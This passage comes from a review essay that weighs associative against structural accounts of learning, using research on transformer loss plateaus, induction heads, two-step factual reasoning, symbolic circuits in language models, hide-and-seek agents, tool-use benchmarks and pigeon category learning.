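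*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines how attention changes before a jump. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to copy the first number in a sequence and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17, so that 3, 9, 12 becomes 3, 12, 4. During the plateau, the network got the first number right and then tended to repeat a single number. Every training step used new examples, so the plateau could not come from memorisation, unlike the plateau in grokking.

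The researchers measured how much of the network's attention went to the numbers it needed. This share rose gradually from near zero to about 80%, and it had already grown noticeably while the loss was hardly falling. They then changed the attention directly:

| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the right numbers by 10 from the start | Faster learning |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer plateau |
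| Start with the finished attention weights and token representations, and relearn the rest | No significant plateau |
| Start with the finished hidden layer and relearn the rest | Plateau remains |
| Start with the finished token representations and output layer, and relearn the rest | Plateau remains |

Baherwani and colleagues found the same thing on harder tasks. In one, a network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. Its loss fell in a series of jumps. In the jump they examined most closely, two attention heads together found the three input bits that determined one output bit. When they steered attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In another task, the rule for each cell in a row of 512 depended on a few nearby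 cells in the previous row. Without help, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the right attention they began to improve after about 100.

In these tasks, most of the delay came from learning which earlier items mattered. Once attention supplied the right items, the transformers learned what to do with them by gradual correction, without a significant plateau. The transformers had to find the relevant items themselves, whereas Löwe and colleagues' networks received the colour as a separate input. Gradual correction still succeeded, though slowly.

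Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn. One possible reason is that an attention score is a product of two sets of learned weights, one for the current position and one for the earlier position. Each set may learn slowly while the other is small, as in the example of two weights in a row. Existing proofs of this kind for transformers rest on strong simplifying assumptions, such as extremely small starting weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait.

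### Attention as an associative memory

All of these circuits came from gradual error correction, and an associationist can go further, because attention itself can work as an associative memory. In attention, each earlier position has a key, which is a list of numbers that determines when later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The current position has a query. In the simplified form that Gopalani and Hu used for their main experiments, the output is:

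output = sum over positions of (match between key and query) × value

The match is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The same sum can be rearranged so that the query comes last:

output = (sum over positions of value × keyᵀ) × query

The part in brackets is a grid of connections, in which each earlier position has strengthened the links between its key and its value. Suppose a text contains "red box" and "blue cup", where "box" has the key (1, 0), for "red", and "cup" has the key (0, 1), for "blue". A query of (1, 0) then retrieves only "box". A query of (0.9, 0.1), for a colour much like red, retrieves 0.9 of "box" and 0.1 of "cup". The grid thus associates keys with values and generalises by resemblance, and this happens while the model reads, without any change to its weights. Standard attention does not reduce to a single such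 grid, because it converts the matches into shares, but it also retrieves values according to how well their keys match the query.

Stored links also appear inside the rotation circuit. Nanda and colleagues found that the score each attention head gives a number, before the scores are converted into shares of attention, comes from a table with one entry per number. Each entry on its own looks like an ordinary link between a symbol and a strength.

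A defender of structure can reply that the new ability depends on how the links are arranged. The 113 entries in each of those tables closely follow a wave, and the network needs such regular relations among its numbers to add pairs it has never seen. In the induction head, the memory can predict the next word only because an earlier head has made each word's key represent the word before it. If each word had only itself as its key, "red" would retrieve "red" instead of the word that came after it. The memory links particular words, but the circuit that sets it up responds to the relation "comes right after", whatever the words are.

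This objection refutes the claim that these networks store only separate links between particular stimuli. It does not refute the associative account of learning, since gradual correction produced both the wave and the keys. We also learn little from this evidence about general concepts such as cause or support, because a circuit can handle order in a text or position on a circle without involving either.

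One of the model's errors on the Harry Potter passage fits both sides of the argument. The passage mentions Mrs Dursley twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After its induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted "Dursley" again. An associationist would predict that error from two pairings of "Mrs" with "Dursley". But the model linked the two words while processing the passage, after only two examples, and the same circuit would have done so with any other name.

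## Does the new ability transfer to problems the network was not trained on?

An induction head can predict a name after "Mrs" even if that name never followed "Mrs" in the training data. Success on such new cases is better evidence of what a network has stored than a sudden rise in its score, because strengthening a few associations can also produce a sudden rise. But an association helps only when its cue, or something like it, appears again, so problems in which no trained cue points to the right answer are a harder test of the associative account.

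New problems can differ from the training problems to three degrees. A new example of a trained kind has the same form as the training problems, like the test puzzles in the Manufactoria study. A new combination joins familiar parts in a way that training never did, as when Epstein's pigeons first saw the loose box and the banana together. The largest difference is a problem that needs a new rule, which no rearrangement of trained parts will solve. Suppose a learner has practised completing sequences that repeat their first word, such as "cat lamp cat", and "cat" has always come first:

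| Grade of transfer | Test | What links that generalise by resemblance predict |
|---|---|---|
| New example of a trained kind | "tiger lamp …" | Success, which weakens as the words become less like the trained ones |
| New combination of trained parts | "lamp cat …" | The wrong answer "cat", because that was always the word to repeat |
| Problem that needs a new rule | The third word must differ from the first two | The old habit of repeating a word |

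These predictions can be tested only if researchers define resemblance in advance. A network can learn which items to treat as alike, as the arithmetic networks did when they placed numbers on circles, so an associationist who defines resemblance after seeing the results can explain any success.

### Learning from hundreds of problems

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys 344 discrimination problems, each with a new pair of objects, only one of which earned food. Medin (1972) points out that the first trial of each problem could only provide information, because nothing about two new objects shows which one earns food. On the early problems, the monkeys improved gradually from trial to trial. By the end, they were nearly always right from the second trial on.

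The monkeys gained this ability by slowly solving hundreds of problems, though it might have looked like insight to anyone who saw only the late ones. Links between particular objects and food can't explain it, because the objects kept changing. An associationist can instead propose that the monkeys learned a habit of choosing "the object that just gave food", a cue that recurs in every problem. Using this cue requires a short-term memory like the one Lind and Vinken added to their model. The cue is also a relation between an object and a recent event, whatever the object looks like, so a defender of structure would call the habit a rule. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here because Harlow's problems were all new examples of one kind.

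In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave a neural network similarly varied practice to teach it new combinations of words. Each training episode showed the network some instructions with their meanings, then asked it to interpret another. According to *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), the researchers shuffled the meanings of the basic words for every episode, so remembering them from earlier episodes did not help. The network scored highly on two standard tests of combining words and generalised much as people did on a third. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) replies that this success depends heavily on details of the practice data, and that the trained network still fails to behave systematically.

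### Questions that need two facts

A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle, and that Michelle was born in 1964, should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether networks can do this without writing down the intermediate name. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts, so the network had learned the other 5% but had never been trained on questions that combined them.

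After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of new questions about practised facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, which is another case of grokking. It scored zero on questions that joined two unpractised facts, even after two million steps.

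The late jump depended on how much practice the network had with two-step questions. When it trained on 18 of them for every practised fact, it answered 96.7% of the new questions correctly before it had mastered the training questions. The network still transferred what it had learned, but without the long delay.

In a second task, the network compared two entities, for example by age, and this time its success extended to facts it had not practised. In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' ages and gave only comparisons between them and entities whose ages it included. The network still got 99.3% of the test comparisons between two entities with omitted ages right, and had inferred most of the missing values. An associationist could describe much of this as linking each entity to a value, but the network also needed a way to compare values that worked for any pair.

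Wang and colleagues traced the difference between the tasks to where the network stores its facts. They replaced the activity at single points in the network with activity from a different question and recorded how often the answer changed. For two-step questions, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the entity in the middle, such as Michelle, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. Information passes through the layers only once, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training did not reward storing unpractised facts there. In a comparison, however, the lower layers look up both facts in parallel, so one copy of each is enough.

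If this explanation is right, an unpractised fact should work as the first step but not as the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found exactly this in a similar network:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |
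| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |

The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presenting them as the network's own internal activity instead of as words. Both failing cases improved substantially, although this extra training included no two-step questions.

A simple chain of associations should succeed in all four cases. If "Barack" and "wife" bring up "Michelle", then "Michelle" and "born" should bring up "1964", much as seeing the box beneath the banana prompted Epstein's pigeons to climb. But the pigeons could see the box, whereas the network produces "Michelle" only as activity in its middle layers, and training linked her birth year to a different signal, the name as input. The failure counts against a general method for combining facts, but a theory in which associations chain freely would not predict it either.

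A network that uses the same layers more than once doesn't need a second copy of the facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that ran the same four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network never learned to combine facts it had not practised combining. With more passes it did, but only after it could correctly answer almost all new questions about practised facts. An ordinary eight-layer network's accuracy on the unpractised combinations stayed at zero, although it did as much computation as the network with two passes. All these networks learned by gradient descent, so the difference in transfer came from their design.

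### Adding facts to a finished network

Those networks had seen the unpractised facts throughout their long training. A learner with a general method should also be able to use a fact it has just learned. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this with networks that reused their layers and had already learned to combine unpractised facts. They taught the networks 2,000 new facts. To prevent forgetting, they also repeated 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions those facts could answer. No two-step training question involved a new fact.

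When a new fact supplied the first step and an old one the second, the trained circuit completed the second step immediately. When the second step required a new fact, the network often identified the intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. He and colleagues conclude that the second half of the circuit transfers less well. On their account, grokking gradually connects memorised facts to a path that the network built early in training, and does not suddenly give it a new way of reasoning. New facts need either another long period of training or many more practice questions. When layers are reused, one copy of a fact is enough in principle, but the network apparently still has to learn to reach that copy from its own internal activity.

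He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking by adding training questions that used the previously unpractised facts, but only as the second step. The network's test score again rose long after it had mastered the training questions, but this late jump did not mean it had formed the usual circuit. It did not reach its answers through the entity in the middle, and it could not combine newly learned facts with old ones. When the added questions used the previously unpractised facts in both positions, the network formed the circuit without a late jump. This took at most 300,000 steps, compared with more than a million for ordinary grokking, and the network transferred equally well.

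### Patterns that work with any word

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues tested Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion connections, on patterns made from random words. Each problem gave two examples of a pattern, followed by an incomplete third. After "cat lamp cat" and "river stone river", the right completion of "moon fork" is "moon". If the examples repeat their second word instead, as in "cat lamp lamp", the right completion is "fork". The model was right 95% of the time. Links between particular words could not help it, because the researchers chose the words at random for each problem.

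Yang and colleagues attribute this success to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers represent the last word of each example by its role in the pattern, which is to repeat either the first word or the second. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict which role comes next. Later heads then find the word with that role in the incomplete example.

To check that the early heads carried a word's role and not the word itself, the researchers ran the model on a second text in which the same word had the other role. For example, where the first text had "cat lamp cat" and the incomplete example "moon fork", the second had "lamp cat cat" and "fork moon". The complete example ended in "cat" in both texts, and the right answer was "moon" in both. The researchers then copied the early heads' activity at the end of each example from the second text into a run on the first.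 If those heads had carried only the word, this should have changed nothing. Instead, the model shifted towards "fork", which was wrong in both texts but is the answer the second text's pattern gives for "moon fork".

In another test, the researchers removed heads from each group in turn, starting with the most effective, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the least effective heads in the same layers to get the same effect. These tests used small sets of prompts, and the copying test used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular words, so the abstraction was imperfect.

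Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three families of language models. Copying internal activity between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Much of the circuit is therefore already in the weights, and the examples mainly activate it.

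### Setting links against a rule

Nobody can say exactly which patterns appeared in the training text of a model like Llama3-70B. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, to control which links the networks could learn. In one condition, half the words appeared only as A and half only as B. The last word of the worked example therefore revealed the pattern, because it was an A word only in ABA. A network could solve every training problem by linking each word with a pattern. At test, the researchers swapped the two sets of words, so those links led to the wrong answer.

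The networks failed the swapped test when the vocabulary had 100 words but passed when it was much larger, although links between words and patterns would have solved every training problem in both cases. Learning thousands of separate links may be harder than learning one rule.

Li and Webb also measured how much each network relied on roles. They changed only the part of its internal activity that distinguished the two roles, then counted how often its answer switched to the one the other pattern required. Every word could fill either role in this experiment. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the answer switched in 0% of cases with 50 words, 5% with 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switch rate from 5% to 95%.

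With further training, the switching rate of the networks with small vocabularies eventually rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. These networks had changed their method abruptly with almost no change in their test scores, so accuracy can stay flat even when what a network has stored changes suddenly.

A network without attention also relied on roles once its vocabulary was large enough. Varied training data mattered more than the network's design for these patterns, but the design was decisive in the two-step tasks. Harlow's monkeys also needed variety, because links to particular objects were useless when the objects changed with every problem.

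### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Language models do not always develop a general procedure, even for tasks that have one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the parts of Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. In each of the middle and later layers, about 200 hidden units accounted for most of the layer's contribution, and the researchers could match 91% of these units to simple numerical patterns. One unit, for example, responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

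Several rules of this kind can together give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules of thumb.

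To test whether these rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the units that implemented one rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off units from several rules that applied to a problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of units from rules that did not apply.

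On average, more of the units that each apply a rule were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the relevant units together gave the correct answer slightly less support. Some units failed to respond to cases that their rule should have covered, whereas a written method such as column subtraction applies to every case it covers.

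The difference between a bag of heuristics and a single procedure is partly a matter of degree. Nanda and colleagues' network also added up scores from several circles, but it used those circles in the same regular way for all numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found units with different and often incomplete patterns. They chose the categories themselves, and the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might use another method.

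They also tracked these rules as a Pythia model trained. The rules accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and at every stage they examined, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method or that the model had suddenly switched to a general one.

This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, even though both teams studied Llama3-70B, because one network can contain an abstract procedure for one task and a collection of narrow rules for another. Small numbers keep the same meaning in every sum, so the network can reuse rules about particular ranges and last digits. Random words have no such regularities, so only their relations to one another can help.

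### What would count against stored links

Success on problems where separate links favour the wrong answer would be the strongest evidence that a network stores more than such links. Li and Webb's networks solved such problems with large vocabularies, even when links would have been enough for every training problem. The copying experiment with Llama3-70B is also evidence against separate links, because it changed a word's role without changing the word. Both results support a structural account of what these networks store. They also give the conceptual account some support, because the patterns depend on sameness, though only in the sense of whether two words are identical. Gradual error correction still produced the ability, as it did the circuits for modular addition and copying.

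The ability of the two-step networks transferred only partly. They answered thousands of questions that they had never seen, and memorised links from whole questions to answers cannot explain this. But they could not freely use new facts as the second step, which a general method for combining facts would allow. Their ability still depended on how they had practised each fact.

It is harder to judge whether the ability transfers to problems that need a new rule. Li and Webb tested their networks on the same patterns they had trained them on, and the two-step networks were tested only on the kind of question they had trained on. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that language models' answers to tasks modelled on invented languages shifted in the direction the rules' meaning required. This happened with all three families of rules, although the models followed the harder rules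 less often. The tests recorded only the models' answers, so they do not show what happened inside the models. Following an unfamiliar rule is also easier than discovering that familiar methods have failed and a new one is needed, which was the problem Köhler set his apes.

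## What does tool use by artificial agents show?

People often treat tool use as a sign of understanding because the right tool depends on how objects act on one another. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, describe a camper who has no hammer and finds the ground too hard for tent stakes. The camper passes over pine cones and water bottles, picks up a rock, and looks for a heavier one if the first fails. Very few animals use objects in such new ways without training.

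An artificial agent could come to use the rock by other means. It might have tried thousands of objects and repeated whatever earned a reward, which is reinforced exploration. A language model might be imitating human text that describes campers using rocks. Or the agent might have a model of how objects behave that it can use to predict what a rock will do to a stake before trying it. Only a model of this kind comes close to the general concepts, such as cause and support, that the conceptual account requires.

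### Boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which describes simulated agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The agents had no human examples to copy, so imitation cannot explain their tool use. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place so that only their own team could unlock them.

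For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each time step if all of them were out of sight, and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They learned with an actor and a critic, as the artificial pigeons did. Over hundreds of millions of games, they went through six strategies:

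| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Locking boxes together, or against walls, to make a fort | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
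| Locking all the boxes before building the fort | Hiders | Later still |

The researchers had expected the contest to end once the ramps were locked. The seekers could ride boxes only because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding, and the box moved with it. Nobody had planned this use of a box, which a child could not copy with a real one. The seekers had found out how objects behave in their simulated world, but reward would have strengthened the trick whether or not they could predict its result.

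The step from using ramps to locking them away took about 10 million games, though it looks abrupt on a plot covering hundreds of millions. The computers ran many games at once and, at the average speed Baker and colleagues report, finished these in under three hours. Played one after another at a game a minute, without breaks, they would last 19 years. The plot also uses averages, such as how far the ramps moved in a game, so it shows when ramp use became common, but a seeker might have used a ramp to get into a fort by chance millions of games earlier. Measured by experience, then, nothing here was as quick as Sultan's solution, which took a few seconds from his pause at the box to his first bite of fruit.

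The opponents' behavior partly explains when new strategies appeared. A ramp is of little use to the seekers until the hiders build forts, so each new strategy changed which actions the other team's rewards would strengthen. But this cannot fully explain the timing, because the hiders had been building forts for about 75 million games before the seekers learned to use ramps.

Variety in training mattered too, as it did for Harlow's monkeys. With one agent on each team and seven boxes of fixed shape, all six strategies appeared as long as the walls and starting positions varied from game to game. Without walls, only two strategies appeared, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields.

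### What the hiders and seekers could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents on five other tasks, comparing them with agents that started from random weights and agents previously rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

| Task | Result after hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
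| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | No better in the end than starting from random weights, and slightly slower to learn |

The shelter task should have suited agents that had spent hundreds of millions of games building forts. But when the researchers tested copies of the agents saved at each stage, those from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as later copies. Understanding why a fort blocks the view should have given an agent a head start, whereas habits tied to the situations of one game would be of little help.

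However, the test may underestimate what the agents had learned. Before retraining them, Baker and colleagues replaced the last layer of each network with random weights, so each agent had to relearn how to turn what it knew into actions. They suspect that the agents had the skills, but that these were too entangled with the rest of the game to reuse. Without retraining, the agents coped fairly well with small changes to hide-and-seek, such as six hiders instead of three, or four ramps instead of two. Reinforced exploration accounts for this whole pattern, in which the agents did well in games similar to the training games but benefited little from tool use in other tasks.

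### Physical puzzles solved in a few attempts

People need far less practice. In Allen and colleagues' Virtual Tools game, the player tries to get a red object into a green area by choosing one of three unfamiliar shapes and placing it somewhere in the scene. The objects then move according to gravity and collisions, and if the attempt fails, the player can reset the scene and try again. One puzzle requires launching a ball with a catapult, and another requires propping up a platform so that a ball can roll across it.

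The researchers gave 94 people 14 puzzles each. On average, people solved 81% of them and took 4.5 attempts per puzzle. The average for each puzzle ranged from 1.5 to 9.4 attempts. Some people suddenly found the right idea after several failures, then needed a few more attempts to get the position right.

Allen and colleagues explain this with a model that has three parts:

1. It proposes an action by picking a movable object and placing a tool above or below it, since a tool that touches nothing achieves nothing.
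2. It imagines the result by running a physics simulation four times, with random errors in how objects bounce off each other.
3. It updates its preferences, so that it becomes more likely to propose tools and positions that have worked well.

The model scores each imagined action by how much difference the tool makes:

score = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool ÷ closest distance without it)

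Suppose the ball, left alone, gets no closer than 10 centimetres to the goal. In four simulations with the tool, it comes within 1, 2, 4 and 5 centimetres. The average is 3, which is 70% less than 10, so the score is 0.7. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the model tries the action in the game. If five proposals in a row score too low, it tries the best one so far.

The updating step is reinforcement learning, except that many of the trials are simulated. The model needed an average of 4.2 attempts per puzzle, close to the human average, and the puzzles that took people more attempts were mostly the ones that took the model more.

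The researchers then removed each part of the model in turn, and every removal made it match people less closely. They also tested a network that had no simulation but was trained on 4,500 randomly generated puzzles and used the same updating step during the test. It took more attempts than any other model except random guessing, and it solved puzzles at a rate barely above chance. In a second experiment with ten new puzzles and 50 new people, removing the simulation again made the model clearly worse, but removing the updating step made no reliable difference.

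This is good evidence that a learner needs fewer attempts if it can predict the result of an untried action. It shows little about how a learner acquires that ability, because the researchers built the physics engine into the model, whereas people have handled objects all their lives. The 4,500 puzzles are also little practice compared with the millions of games of hide-and-seek, so a network without simulation might do better with more. Unlike people, the model cannot work backwards from the goal to an intermediate step, so it succeeded only 8% of the time on a puzzle where the player should first get a ball over a barrier.

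### Language models in a laboratory for animals

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a simulated arena where artificial agents take tests from animal research. Researchers build the tests from a few kinds of objects, including rewards that stand in for food. The full set has 900 tasks at ten levels, from fetching visible food to using tools to reach it. More than 60 entrants competed on these tasks in 2019 without seeing them in advance. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best agents did much worse than a child in seven of the ten categories.

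Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of the tasks to three language models that could also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models steered by writing short commands, such as one to turn 90 degrees. The 59 children aged six to ten who had done the same tasks in an earlier study did better at every level. The models completed some of the simplest tasks, but their success rate was close to zero at the harder levels, including the one that required tools. Showing them a worked example made no notable difference overall.

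The low scores at the tool level do not show that the models misunderstood tools. The models received only one picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned right around could miss food that came into view during the turn. They also often lined up almost correctly but went just past the goal. A model that has trouble reaching food cannot show what it knows about using a stick to get it. The models were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task and started each task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what later models can do.

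### Running code for a reward

Language models have had more success with digital tools. They have usually learned from examples how to call a calculator or a search engine, or they follow instructions about when to call it. A correct call then shows that the model can apply a use that someone taught it.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes models that began to run code without such examples. The researchers started with Qwen2.5 models that had only learned to continue text, and rewarded them for right answers to mathematics problems. Whenever a model wrote a block of Python, a separate program ran it and added the output to the text. A model with seven billion connections averaged 31.0% on seven mathematics tests after training with up to 20 runs of code per problem, compared with 22.7% after training without code.

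The share of answers that used code first dipped, then rose considerably. The researchers attributed the dip to early difficulties in writing useful programs. The models must have learned to write code from human text, because code use could not have dipped unless they were already writing it before reward had taught them anything. Reward then taught them when to run code. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran just one program, although the models were free to run more. This is reinforced exploration applied to a habit learned by imitation.

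People designed Python for jobs such as calculation and have written about it at length, so the models did not have to discover what it is good for. Finding a use for an unfamiliar object is different, because nobody has supplied the link between the object and the task.

### Choosing and improvising physical tools

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models choose physical tools. The models saw pictures of numbered objects, read a description of a task, and had to say which objects to use or answer "None". The best model, GPT-5, scored 62% overall, while five people who took the same test scored between 88% and 93%.

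| What the question requires | Example | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the usual tool | A kitchen knife for vegetables | 90% | 92–96% |
| Choosing by a property | A cast-iron pan for high heat | 64% | 88–94% |
| Combining objects | Batteries and a remote control | 50% | 85–91% |
| Noticing that a tool will not work | A cracked plunger | 37% | 90–94% |
| Improvising | A coin to turn a screw | 46% | 82–89% |

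Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures with broken tools to shallow associations between a tool and its usual job. A link between "plunger" and "blocked drain" would make a model likely to choose a plunger even if it was cracked. GPT-5's better score at improvising is not evidence of deeper understanding, because people have often written about turning screws with coins, and the model could have learned that association too.

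However, the models did poorly partly because they missed visual details. GPT-5's score on broken tools rose from 37% to 55% when it examined an enlarged picture of each object before answering, which closed about a third of the gap to people. The score is also easy to inflate. One small model got 56% on these questions because it tended to answer "None" to everything.

*Beyond APIs* (2026) reports that the main weakness of the 13 models it covers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was matching tools to tasks, which they failed to do even when they had perceived the scene correctly. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests unusual uses of objects. It uses a database of about 4,000 objects and more than 150,000 uses that their parts and properties make possible. It found that increasing model size soon stopped improving results on these problems, and that strong general reasoning did not reliably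 help. Writing out the reasoning step by step helped only a little.

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) proposes training models to prefer answers that connect an object's visible properties with the uses those properties allow. A learner that links "flat, thin and rigid" with "turns a screw" could choose a coin, a key or a metal ruler, whereas one that links only the word "screwdriver" with that use could choose only a screwdriver. If such training works on objects that are new to the model, it would show that associations can support improvisation when they link the right properties to uses.

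A model can answer questions about pictures without finding out whether its choice works. Other weaknesses appear when models have to act. *DeepPHY* (2025) reports that most models failed to beat a simple baseline on interactive physics puzzles, and even the best fell far short of people. Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, used a classic computer game in which the player builds machines out of odd parts. Large commercial models planned well but had trouble locating things on the screen precisely enough to carry out their plans. A poor score in such a game may therefore reflect poor aim, as it may in the Animal-AI arena.

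### Tests that separate the explanations

Reinforced exploration, imitation and a usable model of objects can all produce the right choice of a familiar tool. They predict different behaviour when researchers separate what an object looks like from what it can do, and when they count failures:

| Explanation | New look, same function | Same look, function removed | Attempts before the first success |
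|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced exploration | Ignores the object unless it resembles a trained one | Tries it until it has failed often enough | Many, unless an old habit happens to fit |
| Imitation of human text | Succeeds if people have described such an object or use | Chooses it unless the text also covers the fault | One if people have described the solution, otherwise many |
| Usable model of objects | Chooses it if the relevant properties are visible | Rejects it if the fault is visible | Few, with each failure guiding the next attempt |

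Researchers could keep a hammer's function but change its look by making one in an unfamiliar shape and leaving it unnamed. It would have to be visibly heavy and hard, because otherwise even a person could not tell what it was good for. The hide-and-seek agents could not have taken this test, because their networks received boxes and ramps as separate, labelled kinds of object. The agents never had to recognise a ramp by its slope.

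The broken tools in PhysToolBench look like working tools but cannot do the job, like the spiked box that Cook and Fowler gave their pigeons. A fair version would show each broken tool and an intact one in otherwise identical pictures, and count a success only if the agent rejects the broken tool and chooses the intact one. An agent that always answered "None" would then score zero. The researchers should also ask the agent to describe the damage. If it reports that a plunger is cracked but still chooses it, the mistake was not caused by failing to see the crack.

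Counting attempts requires a record of the agent's practice as well as its test. In hide-and-seek, researchers could check whether ramp use grew out of rare accidents by logging when a seeker first entered a fort by ramp and how many games passed before it happened again. The content of the first attempt matters too. Allen and colleagues included six pairs of puzzles that differed only in a small detail of the objects or the goal. In four of the pairs, people's first attempts already differed between the two versions. Reward for earlier attempts at the same puzzle cannot explain this difference, because there were no earlier attempts. The same comparison for a language model would need unpublished puzzles, since a model trained on the solution can succeed at once without predicting what its actions will do.

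## Does a structure built by association still count as association?

Researchers who agree on all the facts about an agent's practice and failures may still disagree about whether to call it associative, because the word can apply to its learning rule, to what it has stored, or to how it uses what it has stored. People often show that the learning rule is associative and then assume that everything the learner does is associative too.

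### The associative learning paradox

Lind finds it paradoxical that people praise associative learning for producing programs that beat humans at video games, Go and chess, but don't credit it with flexible behaviour in animals. He writes that researchers on animal minds often don't mention it, and that those who test for it commonly consider only its simplest forms, so they may reject it too easily.

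Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue (2023) took up the paradox in *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, using a task designed to make rules useless. Pigeons saw patterns of stripes that varied in width and tilt, and pecked one of two buttons to sort them into categories. On a graph of width against tilt, the patterns lay in two rings, one inside the other. The researchers cut each ring into four sections and divided the sections between the two categories. No rule about width or tilt alone could sort the patterns correctly, and neither could a rule that separated the inner ring from the outer one.

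The four pigeons began at about 50% correct and reached an average of 68%. According to the University of Iowa's *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023), no pattern ever appeared twice. The birds must therefore have generalised from similar patterns rather than memorised individual ones.

Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, reproduced the birds' learning on this task and three others with a small model that has only two adjustable settings. Each pattern activates the points around its position on the model's map. Every point is linked to each response, and feedback corrects the links of the active points. Like the birds, the model did better on patterns from the middle of a section than on those near the edges, where similar patterns could belong to the other category.

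An easier task provided stronger evidence that the pigeons were not using rules. Some birds learned to sort the patterns by one feature, either width or tilt, until they were 85% correct. The researchers then made the other feature decide the category. A learner that discovered the new rule should have improved quickly on all patterns. The pigeons instead stayed accurate on patterns whose answer had not changed, began near chance on unfamiliar ones, and began well below chance on those whose answer had reversed. They relearned gradually, and the results were much the same when both tasks required combining width and tilt.

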